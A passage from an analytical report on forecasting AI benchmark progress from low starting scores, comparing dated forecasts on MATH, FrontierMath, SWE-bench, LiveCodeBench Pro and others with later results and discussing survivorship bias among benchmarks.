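The size of the steps is more informative. Going from 3% to 10% requires a gain of 1.28 in log-odds, which is less than Devin's gain over Claude 2 (2.09) or the step on ARC-AGI-3 (1.63). Forecasters should therefore take seriously the chance that a benchmark at 3% will have its next record above 10%, even if the score first stays flat for a year.

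The largest steps usually came with a new method. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, described three such periods on its podcast. Models of roughly GPT-4's generation could suddenly handle easy language questions, reasoning models saturated some mathematics tests, and coding agents then made many software tasks feasible. SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-1 fit this pattern, although on SWE-bench even the first crude agents produced a large gain.

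New methods don't raise scores equally on every benchmark. Burnham's counterexample is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Its scores jumped when o1 appeared, but by his account it didn't saturate until the winter of 2025. Experts had checked each other's questions carefully, which made the set expensive to build and may have delayed saturation.

Scores also rose appreciably between the big steps. On SWE-bench, many teams working on the same basic idea raised the top score from 13.8% to 19.27% in less than five months. A smooth curve describes stretches like that reasonably well, but it fails when a method that hardly anyone has tried turns out to work.

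### Contest problems and long practical tasks

Most of the benchmarks where scores rose quickly consist of contest problems, mathematics or puzzles, so they might be weak evidence about practical work. SWE-bench is the main exception, and scores on it took much less time to reach 20% than scores on APPS did. That difference probably has more to do with release dates than with the type of task. APPS appeared in 2021, when language models were far weaker, and scores on several contest-style benchmarks from 2025 rose faster than on either.

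SWE-bench tasks are also short. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original issues. In SWE-bench Verified, they estimated that 196 of the 500 issues would take under 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour. A rapid rise on such tasks is limited evidence that scores will rise rapidly on work that takes people weeks.

AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to work of that length. Its 91 tasks come from simulated projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files to search. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three of them (confidence interval roughly 1% to 9%). Each attempt cost more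 than $31 on average.

As on APPS, all-or-nothing scoring may hide how close the models come to completing a task. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would complete the task about 3% of the time. Halving its error rate on each criterion, from 16% to 8%, would raise that to about 19%. The Decoder notes that strong models tend to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that require combining several sources, so many of their failures may well be near misses.

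This is too hopeful, though, for the 31 of 91 tasks on which no model got more than half of the marks. If a model meets each of 20 criteria half the time, halving its error rate raises that to 75%, but it would still complete the whole task only 0.3% of the time. Scores on AA-Briefcase could plausibly rise quickly at first and then slow down when only those tasks remain.

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which covers long assignments in eleven fields. One finance task requires a model to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best overall score was 12%, too high for the table, but the business site Under30CEO reported that nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law. By then, the leading models had already come close to perfect scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so models are clearly worse at practical work of this length than at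 mathematics. AA-Briefcase and GDPx are both too new to show whether models will also improve more slowly at such work.

The Remote Labor Index gives a little more evidence that some practical tasks remain hard for AI. It uses real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, and people judge whether the customer would have accepted the AI's version. Burnham contrasted it with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of shorter and more self-contained office tasks, which was close to saturation when he spoke. On the Remote Labor Index, AI systems still made gross errors, and one that was asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob.

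### The benchmarks that disappear

A record like this can be too optimistic even with a fixed rule, because researchers can apply the rule only to benchmarks they know about. Suppose 100 benchmarks stand at 3% and 40 of them reach 20% within two years. If people keep publishing results for 90% of those that rise but only 30% of those that stall, a later survey will find 36 that rose and 18 that stalled. Two-thirds of the benchmarks in the survey will have risen, compared with 40% of the original 100.

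Akhtar and colleagues' study of saturation shows how sensible choices can create such a filter. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major AI developers. To ensure they had enough data, they kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had a fairly current leaderboard with several models. A benchmark that developers had tried once and abandoned could hardly have met these criteria. The researchers then added other benchmarks, including highly cited ones, and they acknowledge that the final set of 60 may overrepresent popular benchmarks.

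After allowing for benchmark age, they also found no significant link between saturation and popularity, measured by citations or by the number of developer reports. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out most unused benchmarks, which are the ones that matter for survivorship bias.

Progress can also look slower than it was when developers stop using a benchmark. The last SWE-bench Lite entry that Martinez and Franch counted dates from 27 June 2025, and the best score was 60.3%. Plotted alone, the Lite scores would look like a plateau. But developers submitted steadily to SWE-bench Verified over the same period, and the record there was 76.8% by September, so they had moved to another test. The APPS row in the table has the same weakness, because its last score dates from November 2024 and much stronger models have appeared since.

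Older benchmarks that started near zero may also be a poor guide to newer ones. Burnham recalled that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero". When models could do very little, they scored low on almost any task, even one that was only slightly too hard. A benchmark that starts near zero in 2026 has to use tasks that much stronger models can't do, and models may take longer to master those.

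ARC-AGI-3 counts against this worry because its makers designed it when models were already strong, and its top score still passed 20% within four months, but one fast rise can't settle the matter. AA-Briefcase and FrontierMath Erdős will be less biased tests than the other eight benchmarks in the table because they were recorded at 3%, before their later scores could affect whether anyone remembered them.

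## How forecasts made from low scores turned out

Dated forecasts test the three views more fairly than a list of old benchmarks does, because forecasters made them before knowing which scores would rise. Since 2021, several groups have published such forecasts for benchmarks on which AI systems scored only a few percent.

### MATH, starting from 6.9%

The earliest projection came in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They assumed the score rises by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in model size. In their tests, GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases, or about 10^35 parameters in total.

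A logistic curve through the same two scores reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters. The choice of curve changes the estimate by 16 powers of ten, but either model would be impossibly large.

The straight line predicted the effect of model size quite well. It gives about 10% for a model as large as PaLM, which scored 8.8% before its mathematical training. It failed to predict later scores because researchers could also change things other than size.

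One of MATH's makers, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, then paid for outside forecasts. In August 2021, participants on the prediction platform Hypermind estimated the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. Their first set of forecasts came due on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
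| Something Something v2 (actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Only the CIFAR-10 score, which measures a model's robustness to deliberate attacks, rose more slowly than they expected. The forecast for MATH, the only one of the four benchmarks that had started near zero, missed by far the most. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

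Minerva's score of 50.3% was published on the day the first forecast was to be judged. If it had come out a day later, it would not have counted against that forecast, but the later forecasts would still have been too low. The forecasters expected 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt found the 52% surprisingly high when he first saw it. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, and by 2025 models had scored above 97% on a subset of 500 problems.

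The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that faced no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even in 2026.

The Hypermind forecasts look much more reasonable in log-odds, where they imply a gain of about 0.7 a year, close to a logistic curve. The actual gain was 2.6 in the first ten months, nearly four times what the forecasters expected for that period, and then 0.8 in the following year. Applying their expected gain for the second year to Minerva's 50.3% would have given a prediction of 65% for June 2023, not far from the actual 69.6%. The forecasters' curve was about right, but they started it from a record far below what existing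 methods could achieve.

The forecasters also had no trend to extend, because the benchmark was only a few months old. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed in their first year. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A single example chosen after the results were known is weak evidence, but it would have been a reason to give a wider range.

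### The second year on MATH

After Minerva, Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023. Besides looking at trends, he listed possible improvements and guessed how many points each could add: 8 or more from better ways of combining a model's answers, 5 from more mathematical training data, and 3 to 5 from better prompts for step-by-step reasoning. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points.

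The record rose by 19 points. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that this result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. His reasoning was less accurate than his forecast of the total. The new record came from GPT-4 after further training on its own worked solutions, which its developers meant only to tidy up the format. He estimates that this training added about 8 points, a gain he had not expected. He had also forgotten that newer models usually learn from more data as well as being larger.

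The improvement he had ranked highest, a better way of choosing among answers, did appear in the same research and added about 10 points. It didn't count because it relied on training data that the rules excluded.

Steinhardt judged that he and the forecasting site Metaculus had done best overall. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU, but this time the MATH result was within their range. Forecasting MATH had become easier for everyone, since the starting score was now 50% and the largest one-time gain had already happened.

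### A bet against rapid progress

The 2022 bet on seven AI milestones had two versions. A forum user called Tomás B. took the even-odds version, which ran to the start of 2026, for $500 a side. In the other, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one milestone by 2030. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted, staking $1,500 against their $500.

At 3:1 odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the second bet to break even, and Barnett said from the start that he would probably lose it. The bet was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that they were confident progress would be slow. Some commenters also complained that people could expect AI to advance quickly and still sensibly refuse those odds.

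After Minerva, Barnett put his chances of winning at 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for the 2030 deadline, exactly break-even. He conceded in March 2023, before he had lost, and Besiroglu conceded that December. They were probably right to concede, because two milestones were enough to lose, and by the first deadline models had passed 97% on the MATH subset and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

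Barnett's own list of errors is mostly about the tests. Apart from the trends he had failed to extend, the faulty tests in APPS and the routine problems in MATH (about 80% of the set, by his estimate), he found that:

- random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% was less impressive than he had assumed;
- an IMO gold medal was probably easier to win than he had been led to believe;
- most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, so asking a self-driving car to cover that distance with less than one major mistake was not as demanding as he had thought.

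He still defended only one of the seven predictions, which was that no robot would soon be able to load and unload a dishwasher reliably at human speed.

The APPS milestone required a public document showing a score above 80%, but the recorded scores stop at 34.8%, well before models began to beat human finalists in live contests. Someone who bet against the milestone being reached could therefore have won while being wrong about how good models would become at contest programming.

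Confident forecasts proved both too pessimistic and too optimistic. One commenter expected AI to still fall short of the MATH, APPS and IMO milestones in 2030, and another expected it to reach all seven milestones by 2024. Both were wrong, since AI systems reached the IMO standard in July 2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accurate prediction. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

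| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models help with all four outcomes, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake about the speed of AI than to four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would understate the chance that all four would happen, giving about 1 in 500 from the specialists' figures and about 1 in 32,000 from the superforecasters'.

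The top score on MATH had already risen above a few percent when most participants gave their final answers, but some had expected little progress at first. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters initially gave a 5% chance that the score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had already reached 50.3% around the time they answered, and the record passed 55% in 2023. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had not anticipated Minerva, and that some of the specialists may simply have known about it.

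General caution about technology can't explain the participants' low AI forecasts, because they were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

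Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in their careers and many expecting rapid AI progress, to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result:

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
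|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

(RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 1 is the level of a human expert. The OSWorld interval figure probably uses an earlier result of 66.3%.)

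The FrontierMath forecast combines two groups that erred in opposite directions, which makes it look almost perfect. Some people answered when the best score was 2%, and others answered after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it, which puts the medians at roughly 11% and 51%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had exceeded the earlier median before 2025 began.

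The people who forecast from a score of 2% therefore badly underestimated progress. Extending a curve through 2% and 24% would have been no better, because o3 scored 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release. A logistic curve through those two scores reaches 83% after one more month, double what AI systems had reached a year later.

OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's own best result for o3 was 18.7%, so on its tests the score rose by 22 points during the year rather than 17.

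On RE-Bench, respondents expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human result within a year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) calls this forecast bullish, but the actual result was slightly higher. The forecast may have been too low by more than that, because the result covers only five of the seven tasks and some of the strongest models had not been tested.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents expected scores close to saturation, arguing that scores typically rise quickly on the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tests had held scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, which would make the median forecast of 88% unreachable without contamination.

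### LiveCodeBench Pro

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters between 20 November and 20 December 2025, when the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems was 6.7%. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% (5 of 15 problems), matching the 2030 forecast almost as soon as the survey closed.

The panel disagreed widely about the longer term. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, and their forecast could still be right.

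The size of the median expert's error is uncertain, because the question counts the best result on any quarter's problems. Suppose a model's true solve rate is 14%, as the median expert predicted. It has about a 5% chance of solving at least 5 problems in a set of 15, which is a score of 33% or more. With four such sets in a year, the chance of doing so at least once is about 18%, and higher if several models of similar strength try. A score of 33% is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the forecast was too low.

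### Forecasts for 2026

Few forecasts for 2026 that began from a very low score have results yet, and changes to the benchmarks have made some of these forecasts impossible to judge. In *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, Metaculus asked for the best results before September 2026. It annulled the part about FrontierMath's Tier 4, probably because Epoch AI had replaced the problem set in June. The other parts covered benchmarks where scores were already high.

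Older questions can have similar problems. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was still unresolved after its planned resolution date in August. By then, developers mostly reported scores on the 500-problem subset.

One forecast on the same site was probably too high. In late 2025, the median forecast from 54 people for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026 was 51.9%, with a range of 40.1% to 62.5%. Good Judgment Open put the record at 38.3% in January. Scores on that exam depend on whether a system can use tools, so the official answer may differ.

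Measures that combine many tasks have been easier to follow. In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that by the end of the year METR's longest time horizon would reach 24 hours and the top score on Epoch AI's combined capability index would rise from 154 to 169. The time-horizon forecast already looked clearly too low in early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

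The second forecast was close to a simple extrapolation, because the index had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September, slightly ahead of that pace. This supports extrapolating a combined index, which is easier to predict than a single benchmark.

### Whether extrapolation beat judgments of difficulty

Cybench is the best evidence for extrapolation. The median forecast was 20 points too low, and Epoch AI found two likely causes in the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents wrote in general terms about how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to hide high scores because these might suggest that a model was dangerous. Barnett's regrets about MMLU and computing power also support extrapolation.

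On FrontierMath, forecasts based on problem difficulty and on early scores were both too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score well above 50% by the end of 2025. The reviewer thought even 75% reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do graduate mathematics should solve about three quarters of them. The actual score was 40.7%. The reviewer later concluded that the difficulty tiers didn't match how hard the problems were for AI, and that o3's jump had influenced the forecast too much. Simulations based on the few scores then available had also pointed to a higher result, so extrapolation wouldn't have corrected the error.

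The tournament is of limited help here because most of its 38 questions had nothing to do with AI benchmarks, and many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters couldn't beat a program that extended each trend, and the groups' median forecasts couldn't clearly beat it either. But individuals also failed to beat a program that predicted no change, a prediction that would have been badly wrong for MATH.

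In the 2025 survey, forecasters' general views about AI made little difference to their accuracy. People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39).

The timing of a forecast seems to have mattered more than the method. The next table shows the gains in log-odds that the median forecaster expected and the gains that followed:

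| Forecast | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (before o3) | 2% | about 11% | 40.7% | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | 6.7% | 14% | at least 33% | 0.8 | at least 1.9 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (after o3) | 24% | about 51% | 40.7% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

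In the three forecasts that started from scores below 7%, the actual gain was two to four times the forecast gain. Each time, a new model or method soon produced a large jump that the median forecaster had not allowed for. After o3's jump on FrontierMath, forecasters expected too much progress. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH, made after Minerva's jump, was roughly right. He had asked which improvements were still available instead of assuming that the last one would repeat.

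Three cases that began with low scores are too few to establish a rule, and one of them is based on just 15 problems. But they suggest that when a score is at a few percent, forecasters should assign a higher probability to a sudden rise than people usually have.

### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 of the 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias. But when he separated them by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that.

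One interpretation is that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere take longer to appear. Prieto doubts the data can support much of this. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that scientists use mainly for simulations, and the number of new papers over a few months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

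Respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern about technology, predicting that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. But they underestimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals for revenue contained the result, a worse record than on any of the five benchmarks.

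Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, as with the old record on MATH. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which would still have been too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.
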